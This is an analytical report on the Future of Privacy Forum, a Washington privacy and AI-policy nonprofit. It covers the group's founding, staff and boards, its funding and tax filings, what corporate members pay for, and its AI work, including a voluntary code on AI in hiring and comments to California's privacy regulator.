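# The Future of Privacy Forum: funding, membership, stance and influence on AI policy

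## What the Future of Privacy Forum is, who runs it and what it stands for

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) is a nonprofit organisation in Washington, D.C. It works on data protection (the rules for how companies and governments collect and use information about people) and the governance of artificial intelligence. Two privacy specialists, Jules Polonetsky and Christopher Wolf, started it in November 2008. Its staff of about forty analyse laws and bills, write guidance, train regulators and company lawyers, and run meetings for corporate privacy officers, academics, advocates and officials. Companies, foundations and government grants pay for the work. FPF's legal name is the FPF Education and Innovation Foundation, a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which lets donors deduct their gifts.

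FPF presents itself as a neutral meeting place. Some critics have called it a voice for industry, and in 2025 others accused it of promoting heavy regulation of AI. It first drew complaints from opposite sides within a month of opening.

### The founding

Polonetsky was a New York state assemblyman and New York City's consumer affairs commissioner before becoming chief privacy officer at DoubleClick, the online advertising company that Google later bought, and then at AOL, which he left to run FPF. Wolf was a litigator at the law firm Proskauer Rose, though later accounts often place him at Hogan Lovells. He joined that firm's predecessor only in May 2009, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) notice *Wolf joins Hogan & Hartson* (2009).

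The dispute at the time was over behavioural targeting, which means recording what people do online to choose the advertisements they see. Ad networks had long done this across the sites in their own networks. By 2008 two firms, NebuAd and Phorm, were offering internet providers a way to do it by inspecting all of a subscriber's traffic, and Congress was holding hearings. MediaPost's *AT&T Backs Privacy Group Led By Former AOL Exec* outlined the positions. Representative Ed Markey thought internet providers should need a customer's consent in advance (opt-in), while older ad networks could give notice and let people refuse (opt-out). AT&T, FPF's first funder, wanted opt-in for everyone. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, the online advertising trade association, was preparing a self-regulation plan for the industry.

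FPF's website was due to open on Monday 17 November 2008, with a formal launch that Wednesday. Gage (2008) reported in the San Francisco Chronicle article *Group Hopes to Shape Nation's Privacy Policy* that the founders wanted to influence the incoming Obama administration and develop good practice for businesses. Polonetsky told Gage that they would try to "stop squabbling about opt in and opt out" and work on controls that consumers could use. The founders also wanted companies to talk about how long they kept data and when they deleted it, a goal that the law firm Deeth Williams Wall (2008) highlighted in its newsletter. FPF would document what companies did with data, commission reports and produce educational material. It began with an advisory board of 24.

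FPF's founding text, as printed by a Canadian privacy blog in *The Future Privacy Forum launched in Washington* (2008), said the group would seek transparency and user control "in a manner that is practical for business to implement". That phrase has lasted better than the rest of the text. Polonetsky explained the thinking in a MediaPost interview, *The Future Of The Future of Privacy Forum*. He said trade groups look for a common denominator that a wide range of companies can accept, while advocacy groups press to limit the use of consumer data. In his view, nobody spoke for people who came from the industry, valued personalisation and still thought companies could do much more. His example was the log files of ad servers, which he said companies had no reason to keep for ever because no campaign lasts for ever. Deleting them, he said, would not break anyone's business model. He added that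 FPF would not become a self-regulatory body, issue a seal or write a code of conduct.

On 29 November, Wolf published a column in the Bangkok Post that attacked Google's handling of personal data and praised AT&T, Time Warner Cable and Verizon as examples to follow. *AT&T Launches Google Privacy Attack* (Mark, 2008) pointed out that Wolf's firm represented all three companies and that the column mentioned neither this nor his role at FPF. In MediaPost's *Gloves Come Off*, an executive of the Interactive Advertising Bureau called FPF a "shill" for AT&T, and Jeff Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy, a privacy group that usually opposes advertisers, called it a "stalking horse". Polonetsky replied that the column did not reflect FPF's views. The episode is good evidence that a co-founder failed to disclose a conflict of interest. It is weaker evidence that AT&T decided FPF's positions,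 since AT&T was campaigning for universal opt-in and Polonetsky had just said he wanted to get away from that argument.

### Growth and offices

Polonetsky was FPF's first employee. The IAPP (2019) reported that it had nearly 30 employees by its tenth anniversary in 2019. In December 2025, FPF's *Staff* page listed 42 staff members and about as many senior fellows, who are outside experts, many with posts at universities or law firms.

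FPF opened its first regional office in Israel. Chiavetta wrote in *FPF launches Israel Tech Policy Institute* in 2018 that the choice might surprise people who expected New York or Silicon Valley. FPF expanded to Europe in 2019 and Singapore in August 2021. By 2024 it listed offices in Washington, Brussels, Singapore and Tel Aviv.

In May 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum's *About* page no longer listed an office in Tel Aviv, only those in Washington, Brussels and Singapore. The Israeli work has continued, and *2025 FPF-Israel Annual report* (Dvash and Sinai, 2026) reviewed a year of privacy reform there. But the programme looks small, whether or not it still has an office. On the December 2025 staff page, Michal Sinai, a marketing manager and executive assistant, was the only employee with an Israeli title, and Rivki Dvash was listed as a senior fellow.

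The Brussels office has offered regulators training in how data-driven technology works, and it explains to companies and other outsiders what regulators are likely to do. One report reviewed the enforcement plans of fifteen European authorities for 2021 and 2022. The office's first managing director, Robbert van Eijk, joined after nearly ten years at the Dutch data protection authority, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Appoints Robbert van Eijk as Managing Director for Europe* (2019). Bianca-Ioana Marcu now runs the office with what her OECD speaker biography calls "a small team" of legal and policy experts. She also coordinates FPF's work in Africa, where it has a policy manager and an Africa Council. The office's main public event is the Brussels Privacy Symposium, which it holds with a research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. It scheduled the tenth symposium for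 13 October 2026.

The Singapore office works on a different problem, which is that Asia has no common privacy law. A company that operates in ten countries there may face ten sets of rules. Clarisse Girot, the office's first director and a former official of the French data protection authority, told the Future of Privacy Forum at the launch that most governments in the region would struggle to adopt an approach centred on privacy as a fundamental human right, and that one based only on trade and consumer protection would not suit them either. She wanted the office to act as a "universal adapter" between systems. Much of its output since then compares rules across jurisdictions. IAPP's *Dominic Paulger*, a profile of the office's deputy director, lists a 2022 study of the legal grounds for processing personal data in 14 jurisdictions, a 2023 summary of rules on sending data abroad, and a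 2024 report on how five Asian markets govern generative AI. Josh Lee Kok Thong heads the office today.

### Board, advisory board and staff

FPF has two boards, which outsiders can easily confuse. The board of directors governs the organisation, as in any US charity, and is legally responsible for it. The advisory board is far larger but has no governing role.

Wolf chaired the board of directors for 15 years. In 2024 the board elected Alan Raul, a member for eight years, to succeed him as president and chair. Like Wolf, Raul is a corporate privacy lawyer. He founded the privacy practice at the law firm Sidley Austin and led it for 25 years. He is also a former vice chairman of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's 2024 announcement, he also had a seat on a technology litigation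 committee of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby.

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) says that its directors come from industry, academia and civil society, and that their input keeps its work "independent of any stakeholders". The board does draw on all three groups, but it leans toward industry. In October 2025 FPF added four directors: Anne Bradley, formerly of Nike; Peter Lefkowitz, formerly of Oracle, GE and Citrix; Harriet Pearson, formerly of IBM; and Nuala O'Connor. All four have held senior privacy or legal posts at large companies. O'Connor has also led the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, and Pearson has worked at New York's financial regulator. They joined legal scholars such as Anita Allen, Danielle Citron and Olivier Sylvain, who formerly advised the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices consumer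 privacy in the United States. The directors' careers show that they know the subject thoroughly, but are a weaker guide to whether the board is independent of companies.

The advisory board had grown from 24 people to about 250 by May 2022, according to the list in the Future of Privacy Forum's *2021 Annual Report*. It included the privacy chiefs of Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, well-known academic critics of the data industry such as Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, and staff of consumer groups such as Public Knowledge and Consumer Action. Most of the people listed, though, were company employees. Four entries were companies with no person named (Dell, Macy's, Novartis and Pearson), and the contact for corrections was FPF's membership team. Many of the seats therefore seem to go with a company's membership, and an individual fills them for as long as they have the job.

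Advisory board members meet once a year, by invitation only, for peer discussions and briefings on new rules and technology. The seventeenth meeting was in June 2026. Some have also testified before Congress. In an early blog post, FPF said that four of the six witnesses at a House hearing on consumer attitudes to privacy were advisory board members or, in Microsoft's case, represented a company with a seat on the board.

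Polonetsky has been chief executive throughout and leads the staff, who do the daily work. He and Raul still held their posts when the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) announced its career awards in June. Under Polonetsky, Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna leads global policy and Matthew Reisman has led US policy since December 2025. Reisman came from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, another privacy think tank. Tatiana Rice runs the team that follows US legislation, and a separate group works on AI through FPF's Center for AI.

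### The stance

In their letter in the 2021 report, Polonetsky and Wolf called FPF "centrist" and "independent" and described themselves as "optimists" who believe that technology and data can improve lives "if the right policies, protections, and rules are in place". The current mission statement no longer mentions optimism and refers instead to "principled and pragmatic" practices in data protection, AI and digital governance. FPF's basic position has hardly changed since 2008. It starts from the view that new uses of data are worth having and asks what conditions should apply to them.

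That starting point sets FPF apart from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaigning group founded in 1994. Both organisations call privacy a fundamental right, but FPF's next stated belief is that data protection is a means "to balance rights and freedoms in society". EPIC's *About Us* instead lists things people deserve protection from, including mass surveillance, browser tracking and demographic profiling, and EPIC pursues these protections through advocacy and lawsuits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the best-known digital rights group in the United States, works in much the same way. EPIC's *Proposed U.S. Privacy Legislation* calls for a ban on designs that manipulate people into giving up data, a right for individuals to sue and a new federal agency to enforce the law. FPF's European office held a symposium on the subject in Dublin in 2021, which discussed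 which design principles make an interface clear and which make it manipulative.

FPF also differs from a trade association, which exists to advance its members' interests and so lobbies for a position they can accept. FPF has many of the same companies as members but does not claim to speak for them. Polonetsky told the IAPP in 2019 that FPF's compromises tend to come out "a tick more progressive than a trade group would like to go", and short of what a privacy advocate wanted. That candid description concedes something to FPF's critics, because a compromise one tick beyond a trade group's position is still much closer to the trade group's position than to EPIC's.

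FPF "does not typically support or oppose particular bills", according to its US legislation page in November 2026. Its team instead tracks proposals, compares them with existing laws, works out what compliance would involve, and explains to lawmakers how a requirement would interact with the technology. The tax code does not require this restraint. Charities may lobby within limits, and EPIC, also a 501(c)(3), tells Congress what it wants in a privacy law. FPF has chosen to hold back for a practical reason. Wolf said in FPF's *A Conversation with Christopher Wolf, Founder of FPF* that being centrist and independent lets it bring people with very different views to its meetings. It would probably lose some of them if it fought for or against a bill.

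The rule covers only particular bills, and the word "typically" allows exceptions even there. FPF does take positions on what the law should look like in general. In December 2021 Stacey Gray, then its director of legislative research, urged a Senate subcommittee to back a comprehensive federal privacy law. FPF has also opposed a specific government practice, joining other groups against the release of sensitive student records to police in Pasco County, Florida, for a predictive policing programme. Polonetsky's early promise not to write codes of conduct did not last long. FPF's working groups drafted best practices for facial recognition, connected cars and education technology. FPF also ran a Student Privacy Pledge with a software trade association. More than 220 companies had signed the newer version of this set of public commitments by 2021.

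FPF's analysis can influence legislation even when FPF declines to endorse a bill. Its legislation team says it aims to keep policy "workable for the continued, beneficial use of data and AI". That standard favors continued use, so someone who thinks a given use of data should stop altogether will not find it neutral. A legislator who asks EPIC about a draft clause can expect to hear whether it is strong enough. FPF can be expected to compare the clause with other states' laws and explain what companies would have to change, which may have more influence on whoever writes the next draft.

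## Who pays for FPF and what members receive

Most of FPF's money comes from companies that collect and use personal data. Its *2020 Annual Report* has the clearest public breakdown. FPF took in $9.7 million that year, including $5.1 million (52%) from membership, $2.6 million from grants and $1.6 million from other contributions, with small sums from consulting and events. Draft figures for 2021 combine membership with contributions, which together made up 73% of income. Neither the *2023 Annual Report* (2025) nor the *2024 Annual Report* (2026) has a financial page, so later figures have to come from tax returns.

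The returns show less about where the money comes from, because they count membership fees as "contributions", along with gifts and grants. In 2020 the contributions on FPF's two returns totalled $9,402,565, exactly the annual report's combined total for membership, contributions, grants, registrations and sponsorships. An organisation whose return lists 92% of its income as "contributions" may therefore get most of its income from company fees.

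### Two legal entities become one

FPF filed two returns because it had two legal entities. The original was a social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. Such groups can lobby without a fixed limit, but donors cannot deduct their gifts as charitable donations. FPF later added a charity, the FPF Education and Innovation Foundation, which is now its legal form.

The charity was almost dormant at first, taking in $5,000 in 2013, according to ProPublica's *Fpf Education And Innovation Foundation*, a database page built from its tax returns. The 501(c)(4) took in $2.2 million that year, according to the companion page, *Future Of Privacy Forum*. The charity's income overtook the 501(c)(4)'s in 2017 and was about fifteen times as large by 2020. The 501(c)(4) paid all of Polonetsky's $333,332 salary in 2013, but in 2023 the charity paid all of his $703,381 salary.

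| Year | Charity: revenue | Charity: spending | Charity: net assets | 501(c)(4): revenue | 501(c)(4): net assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.4m | $0.1m | $0.3m | $2.2m | $0.9m |
| 2017 | $4.0m | $1.4m | $2.6m | $2.4m | $1.3m |
| 2018 | $3.8m | $3.9m | $2.6m | $1.0m | $1.7m |
| 2019 | $7.5m | $5.6m | $4.5m | $3.2m | $3.7m |
| 2020 | $9.1m | $7.4m | $6.2m | $0.6m | $1.8m |
| 2021 | $9.8m | $9.1m | $7.0m | $0.2m | $1.8m |
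| 2022 | $10.8m | $12.4m | $5.4m | $1.4m | $3.0m |
| 2023 | $9.1m | $13.2m | $1.4m | $0.2m | $3.1m |

Foundations were probably part of the reason for the change, since they can give to a charity with less paperwork. The 501(c)(4) wound down in 2024. It started that year with net assets of $3.1 million and took in more than it spent, but ended the year with none. It is also no longer on the tax authority's list of exempt organisations. ProPublica's summary does not show where the money went, but the charity most likely received it, as FPF now operates only through the charity.

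### Why the reserves fell

The charity ran deficits of $1.6 million in 2022 and $4.0 million in 2023, which cut its net assets from $7.0 million to $1.4 million. FPF as a whole was somewhat better off, because the 501(c)(4) still had money of its own. Together the two entities had $8.7 million at the end of 2021 and $4.5 million at the end of 2023, with almost all of that loss coming in 2023.

Accounting rules may explain part of FPF's deficit. A US nonprofit generally counts an unconditional grant as income in the year the donor promises it, even if the work takes three years. That produces a surplus at the start and deficits later. But the charity's spending also rose by 78% between 2020 and 2023, while its revenue was $9.1 million in both years. Spending on salaries below executive level doubled, from $2.7 million to $5.5 million.

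The financial strain seems to have continued in 2024. The aggregator Impala's profile of the charity, *FPF Education and Innovation Foundation*, lists revenue of $9.9 million and an operating budget of $14.4 million. If FPF spent that whole budget, the shortfall was about $4.5 million, roughly as much as the two entities together had at the end of 2023. A page on another aggregator, Grantable's *Fpf Education and Innovation Foundation*, lists the charity's total assets as $4.5 million at the end of 2024, down 37% in a year. With reserves this small, FPF depends heavily on its members renewing.

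### What a membership buys

The Future of Privacy Forum sells membership at four levels, each of which includes the benefits of the levels below it.

| Level | Contribution | Main benefits added |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | $100,000 or more | Periodic consultation with FPF staff on internal programmes or product reviews; visits to brief management; strategic guidance from FPF's leaders on public policy; a place on every regional council |
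| Chair's Council | $50,000 | A briefing for staff and management on current privacy topics; a place on the European or Asia-Pacific council |
| Advisory Board Member | $35,000 | A seat on the advisory board; the Privacy Executives Network; tracking and analysis of privacy legislation; training; exclusive briefings |
| Supporter | $15,000 (start-ups and nonprofits only) | Topic groups, such as AI and advertising technology; a monthly call on developments in Washington and the states |

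Most of this is what a company might otherwise get from a law firm or a professional association. In a brochure for prospective members, the Future of Privacy Forum (2023) promised legislative tracking to help them "understand what the regulators are considering" and guidance on moving products forward "in a pragmatic, privacy-conscious way". Members also meet one another often. In 2024 FPF held 75 peer meetings for privacy executives and 92 calls for members at every level. It has separate groups for carmakers, banks, retailers, drug companies and others.

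Product consultation at the top level is more awkward for a think tank because FPF's staff can advise a company privately on a product and then publish guidance on the same kind of technology. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Membership Levels and Benefits* (2015) listed this service at $50,000, as did a later FPF price list. It now costs at least $100,000. The entry price for the top level has not changed since 2015, but an advisory board seat has gone up from $25,000 on the later list to $35,000.

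### The members and the foundations

FPF had about 170 members in 2019, 221 in 2023 and more than 220 in 2024. Its 2020 report lists about 200 corporate supporters as of July 2021. If they paid the $5.1 million that FPF earned from membership in 2020, the average was about $25,000, which was the advisory board price on the older list. One Guardian paying the minimum would have supplied about 1% of FPF's income. FPF does not publish what each member pays, so one could have contributed much more, but based on these figures FPF seems to depend on companies as a group more than on any one of them.

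The May 2022 list names Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM, Meta and Microsoft, all of which develop AI. It also includes banks, carmakers, the data broker Acxiom, and trade associations such as the Network Advertising Initiative. Two law firms on it, Hogan Lovells and Sidley Austin, employed the first and second chairs of FPF's board. AT&T, the original funder, was still a member.

OpenAI was not on the 2022 list. By 2024 one of its lawyers sat on the founding leadership council of FPF's Center for AI, alongside staff from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. This does not prove that OpenAI pays a membership fee, because the council also included a Connecticut state senator and a member of Italy's data protection authority.

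Foundations mostly pay for particular projects. The Gates Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative support FPF's work on children and education. Gates Foundation grant pages titled *FPF Education and Innovation Foundation* record $900,192 over three years for work on student data (2019), and $450,000 (October 2020) and $660,000 (October 2021) to train people in schools and universities who could then train others. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for work on how companies can share data with academic researchers, and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation paid for guidance on digital contact tracing during the pandemic.

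Some of the foundation money also originated in technology companies. Bill Gates co-founded Microsoft, Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, and Eric Schmidt, whose Schmidt Futures was another supporter, used to run Google. The foundations are legally separate from the companies, and grants for student privacy training are poor evidence of a corporate agenda. Still, these foundations diversify FPF's funding less than donors without ties to technology companies would. FPF's lists of "foundation supporters" for 2020 and 2021 also include the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency.

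### Testing the 90% claim

In a Fox News (2025) op-ed, the investor Joe Lonsdale called FPF a "government-funded nonprofit" and counted nearly $5 million in federal obligations to it across the 2023, 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. Polonetsky replied in February 2025 that "over 90% of our funding comes from the private sector" and that the federal money supported training on cross-border data flows and work on privacy-enhancing technologies. His statement now appears below a Future of Privacy Forum (2024) press release.

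The two figures appear to conflict. The $5 million in government money comes to about $1.7 million a year if spread evenly over three years. FPF's revenue was around $10 million, so the government's share would be 17% and the private share 83%.

But an obligation is an agency's legal commitment to pay, and the agency may record it long before the money arrives. The full amount of a five-year grant can appear in the first year's obligations, while the recipient draws it down as it spends money on the work. The annual figures also cover different periods, since the federal fiscal year starts in October and FPF's starts in January. For Polonetsky's figure to hold, federal receipts had to stay below about $1 million a year, as they would have if FPF drew the $5 million evenly over more than five years.

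Total federal awards to FPF are larger than Lonsdale's count. Granted AI, a grant-search service, cites the federal database USAspending for three State Department awards totaling $9.75 million, ten NSF awards totaling $2.6 million and one Department of Energy award of about $210,000. These totals have no start dates and probably include older work, because the NSF was already funding an FPF research network in 2019. But if FPF had received the State Department money alone over five years, it would have averaged nearly $2 million a year, and the 90% claim would be wrong.

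The tax return is a better test because it lists government grants separately. Impala puts these grants at under 5% of the charity's revenue in 2024, or less than $500,000, which supports FPF's account. Some doubt remains because a nonprofit that provides a service to an agency may report the payment as programme service revenue instead of as a grant, and Polonetsky's statement called the federal awards both "grants" and "contracts". The charity had $667,000 of service revenue in 2023, or 7% of its income, though that category can also include fees from private customers.

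So the 90% claim is plausible for 2024, and Lonsdale's count does not refute it, but it is harder to confirm for other years. An audit of federal spending would help. The rules at the time required one from any charity that spent $750,000 or more in federal grants in a year, so FPF should have had to file one if it had been spending $1.7 million a year in grants.

### Does the money change the work?

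If more than 90% of FPF's money is private, and member companies are the largest private source, the defence against Lonsdale strengthens an older concern that FPF depends on industry. Critics first raised that concern in 2008, over AT&T's funding.

Members pay for strategic guidance from FPF's leaders, and they meet officials at its events. In 2024, for example, FPF brought members together with leading data protection regulators at a social event for its fifteenth anniversary. FPF now describes itself as "a membership-focused 501(c)(3)" that supports senior executives and serves as a public voice for "balanced, technology-optimistic policy".

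Members also have some influence over what FPF works on. According to the 2020 report, the advisory board's annual meeting exists partly to "help guide future FPF directions", and a company can buy a seat on that board.

Some members have also helped write FPF's guidance. FPF produced its best practices for AI in hiring with ADP, Indeed, LinkedIn and Workday, all of which sell products that the guidance covers. Three of the four were on the 2022 membership list. FPF named the companies, so readers can take their interest into account. It is unknown whether FPF would have recommended stricter practices without them.

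The tax returns, price lists and annual reports contain no evidence that a funder changed one of FPF's findings. They have no record, for example, of FPF softening a draft after a member complained or dropping a project to keep a donor. But nobody would expect to find such evidence in these documents.

FPF has also published conclusions uncomfortable for its members. In 2021 it warned that the data collected by virtual and augmented reality devices created "severe risks to consumers", when both Meta and the headset maker Magic Leap were members. It then recommended ways to introduce the technology responsibly. FPF's work usually follows this pattern of warning about risks and then recommending responsible ways to proceed, which is as consistent with the outlook it has had since 2008 as with influence from its members.

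Companies can benefit without changing anyone's mind by funding a group whose outlook already suits them. Their money gives that outlook more staff, meetings and publications than it would otherwise have, even if every analyst at FPF writes what they believe. This seems to me a more convincing account of corporate influence than the idea that members dictate conclusions, and FPF's usual assurances do not really address it.

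FPF mainly cites its directors and advisers as the safeguard of its independence. According to FPF's *Advisory Board* page, advisers serve in a personal capacity and do not necessarily endorse its positions. This disclaimer protects a consumer advocate who disagrees with an FPF paper, but it is less persuasive for a company's privacy chief, whose employer may have paid for the seat.

The scholars on the board of directors are a stronger safeguard. Anita Allen and Danielle Citron have university posts and reputations that do not depend on FPF, and the charity paid its directors nothing in 2023. They could object or resign if a donor interfered openly. They would be less likely to notice a gradual drift towards subjects that members care about. They also share the board with Jane Horvath, formerly Apple's chief privacy officer, and Tom Moore, who held the same job at AT&T.

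Outsiders cannot check for such drift by comparing payments with publications. Charities report their large donors to the tax authority but may remove the names from the public copy of the filing. FPF's published lists include supporters' names but not the amounts they gave.

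## How FPF's AI work is made and how it reaches regulators

FPF worked on AI for years before it set up an AI centre. Its staff briefed privacy regulators from around the world on the technology in 2017. Brenda Leong, a lawyer who also handled facial recognition, led what became FPF's "AI and ethics" programme. Much of the early work was teaching. FPF's page *The FPF Center for Artificial Intelligence* lists a discussion for congressional staff, companies and advocates, held with the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and a paper with the software company Immuta on privacy and security risks in machine learning. In June 2019 FPF also wrote to New York's legislature in support of a "well-crafted moratorium" on facial recognition for security in public schools.

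Leong also testified before Congress on facial recognition and, according to FPF, called for an opt-in consent standard, although FPF's founders had wanted to get away from that argument. In 2020 she sent a House task force on AI a written statement about the technology's use in financial services. She now directs the AI division at the law firm ZwillGen.

### The Center for AI

FPF launched the Center for AI in June 2024, with Anne J. Flanagan, its vice president for AI, as the first head. FPF said the Center would help its members deal with AI and also be a "trusted evidence-based source of information for policymakers". Many of those members are companies the policymakers regulate. Polonetsky told Government Technology, in *Privacy Nonprofit Unveils Center for Artificial Intelligence*, that the Center would take on "nitty gritty, practical, painstaking work". He gave the example of working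 out how new AI assessments fit with the privacy assessments governments have required for years.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Center for Artificial Intelligence* page lists 30 founding members of the Center's Leadership Council, 18 of whom work for companies. Most of the others are academics and current or former officials, such as Elizabeth Denham, Britain's former information commissioner. None of the 30 works for a consumer or civil rights group.

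IBM's seat went to Christina Montgomery, its chief privacy officer and the chair of its AI ethics board. Barbara Cosgrove, also a chief privacy officer, represents Workday, which sells software for managing employees. At the launch, Cosgrove welcomed "many years of partnership" with FPF, including a code on AI in hiring that Workday had helped write. FPF says the council supports the Center, a looser role than governing it, but a seat still gives a company a regular way to raise its concerns with the people who write FPF's guidance.

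Stacey Gray, who testified to the Senate on privacy law in 2021, now leads the Center. In late 2026 the Center worked largely on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, and in October it began a series of four online roundtables on them. Another article argued that there is no standard way to measure how well the most advanced AI models protect personal data.

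### Legal analysis and members' groups

FPF most routinely produces legal comparisons. In the summer of 2026, US lawmakers released two of the first bills on AI agents, the federal AI AGENT Act and California's SB 1106, which define an agent in significantly different ways. FPF responded with an article that compared the bills and argued for a shared taxonomy. It also maintains a tracker of 2026 chatbot bills and a collection of material on the EU's AI Act.

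Outsiders see much less of the working groups that FPF runs for its members. Some groups publish documents, and outsiders can usually see which companies took part, but not which proposals a company objected to or what earlier drafts contained. This matters because a definition settled in a working group may later appear in a consultation response or a briefing for lawmakers. The code on AI in hiring is the best example of a working group's product.

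### Codes of practice

FPF published the code in September 2023 with ADP, Indeed, LinkedIn and Workday. Workday called it the result of a "yearlong partnership". In FPF's announcement, Workday's head of public policy said that the company had "co-developed" the code and that the code offered policymakers "a roadmap". So at least one of the companies meant it to influence lawmakers as well as employers.

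The Future of Privacy Forum's *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies* (2023) divides responsibility between developers, which make hiring tools, and deployers, usually the employers that use them. It recommends that developers test their tools for bias and tell employers how they trained each tool and what it cannot do. Employers should check whether their own use of a tool creates further risks, and tell applicants that they are dealing with an AI tool and how it could affect the decision. The paper also recommends that a person remain accountable for the outcome.

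For some kinds of bias, the code uses a rule of thumb from US employment law. If a tool accepts 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants, the women's rate is 75% of the men's. Federal agencies generally treat anything below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. Courts disagree about how much weight the 80% rule deserves, so the code treats it as a minimum.

The code is less strict than its list of highlights suggests. According to the list, the code "prohibits" secret use of AI in hiring and firing and "requires" informed human oversight, but the provisions nearly always use "should". The code advises "extreme caution" with tools that infer a candidate's emotions, and recommends that a company using one publish the tool's purpose and a summary of the evidence that it works.

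No one enforces the code, which creates no body to hear complaints and sets no penalty for ignoring it. It does not call for independent audits, on the grounds that auditors had no agreed technical standards and no binding professional rules. This was a reasonable objection in 2023, but the lack of audits left companies to check themselves. Agencies can enforce the civil rights and employment laws that the code refers to, as they could before it existed.

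The second edition of *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies* came out in August 2026. Gray and Rice (2026) wrote it with experts from Dayforce, LinkedIn, UKG and Workday. They also thanked two outside reviewers, Leong and the general counsel of Beamery, another company in the business. The acknowledgements name no trade union or group representing job applicants.

The main addition is a way to judge how risky a particular use of AI is, based on four factors: how sensitive the data and inferences are, how independently the system works, how close its output is to the final decision, and how much that decision matters. For example, a tool that suggests better grammar to an employee is lower risk. The risk is higher if the employer uses AI on the same writing to infer that the employee is anxious, and flags this to a supervisor. The first edition called for a "human in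 the loop", whereas the second has graduated levels of authority, up to "bounded autonomous action" by the AI system.

Gray and Rice observe that laws often treat all employment uses as high risk, and they argue that the risk depends on the use. If lawmakers agreed, fewer of the drafting companies' products would face the heaviest duties. They are right that risk varies by use, since a tool for scheduling interviews is plainly less dangerous than one that ranks candidates. They also warn that a seemingly low-risk tool can shape an important decision later. But their approach requires someone to classify each use, and under a voluntary code that will be the company that makes or uses the tool. Gray said in the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF and Leading Companies Release Risk Assessment Framework* that auditing and monitoring after release were "no longer optional", but they are still optional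 under the code.

FPF's earlier Student Privacy Pledge had somewhat more force, because regulators could enforce the public promise that education technology companies made when they signed it, from 2014 on. The EFF objected that the pledge covered only services "designed and marketed" for schools, which left out general products that pupils used in class. Ferrari (2021) wrote on the EFF's site that the revised version still gave families "false assurance". In 2022 FPF removed Illuminate Education, the first company to be removed from the pledge, and referred it to the FTC and state attorneys general, according to THE Journal's *Illuminate Education Booted from Student Privacy Pledge* (2022). It later removed PowerSchool, which had suffered a large data breach, after "multiple attempts" to get more information from the company (Future of Privacy Forum, *FPF Removes PowerSchool from Student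 Privacy Pledge*). FPF retired the pledge on 25 April 2025, citing changes in technology and policy. Mollenkamp (2025), in *Edtech's 'Privacy Pledge' Is Going Away*, noted that many states had no student privacy laws when the pledge began and that they now regulate the subject more thoroughly.

### Comments to agencies, and one that can be followed

US agencies generally have to invite public comment before they make a rule, and FPF often responds. A letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) lists its 2024 submissions on AI, including those to the Federal Communications Commission on detecting AI phone calls, the Department of Transportation on AI in transport, and the standards agency NIST on labelling synthetic content. In March 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum (2025) sent the Trump administration comments on its planned AI strategy and applauded the effort.

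FPF now has fewer chances to influence AI rules at federal agencies. The head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said in January 2026 that there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in the agency's rulemaking, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids' Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026). California has been more active, and FPF's requests can be compared with the state's new rule on automated decisions.

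The California Privacy Protection Agency proposed the rule in November 2024. It gave people rights to learn about, and opt out of, the use of automated tools in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. The draft covered tools that replaced human judgement and those that "substantially facilitated" it, meaning a person used the output as a "key factor". The Future of Privacy Forum (2025) replied on 19 February 2025, the deadline for comments.

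FPF's evidence was mostly a comparison of laws. The draft defined a significant decision partly as one that results in "access to" a service. FPF pointed out that 16 other states let people opt out of profiling, and that their laws all refer to the "provision or denial" of services. Those laws mention access only for essential goods or basic necessities. FPF argued that California's wording, read literally, could cover software that manages internet traffic or plans car journeys. It therefore asked the agency to remove the phrase or explain it.

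This is a good argument about drafting but a weaker one about how much protection people need, because sixteen states can share a definition that is too narrow. FPF offered little evidence on how often automated decisions harm people or what the draft would cost businesses.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to the California Privacy Protection Agency on Proposed Rulemaking* lists ten recommendations. The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* describes changes in the direction FPF recommended on at least seven of them.

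| FPF's request | What the agency did |
|---|---|
| Clarify when a tool is a "key factor" in a human decision | Limited the rule to tools used without human involvement |
| Remove or explain "access to" | Removed it, along with insurance, criminal justice and essential goods |
| For duties on training AI, cover systems intended for sensitive uses, instead of any system "capable" of them | Adopted an intent standard |
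| Confirm that a late opt-out does not force a company to retrain a model | Took training out of the opt-out rules |
| Narrow the duty to list all technology used to process data | Limited it to certain uses of automated decision tools |
| Reconsider making board members certify cybersecurity audits | Gave the task to a senior executive |
| Allow flexible privacy notices in virtual and augmented reality | Gave companies more choice over when to show an opt-out notice |

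FPF had also asked for exemptions for cybersecurity and anti-fraud tools, but the agency instead deleted an exception to the opt-out for security and fraud prevention. The narrower definition probably made some of the exemptions FPF wanted unnecessary.

This does not prove that FPF caused the changes. The state's main business lobby, CalChamber (2025), had also attacked the draft and argued that it exceeded the California Privacy Protection Agency's authority. The agency attributed the new definition to "public comments" in favor of bringing it closer to the law elsewhere. The agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, which answers a later round of comments, identifies those comments by number, not author. FPF's reasoning about consistency between states resembles the agency's, but other commenters could have made the same case.

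On the most important point, the agency narrowed the rule further than FPF had asked. FPF had warned that high-risk uses could "escape regulation" if the rule covered only "solely" automated decisions. The final definition comes close to covering only those decisions, but a company cannot avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the tool recommends. The human reviewer must understand the output, consider other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision.

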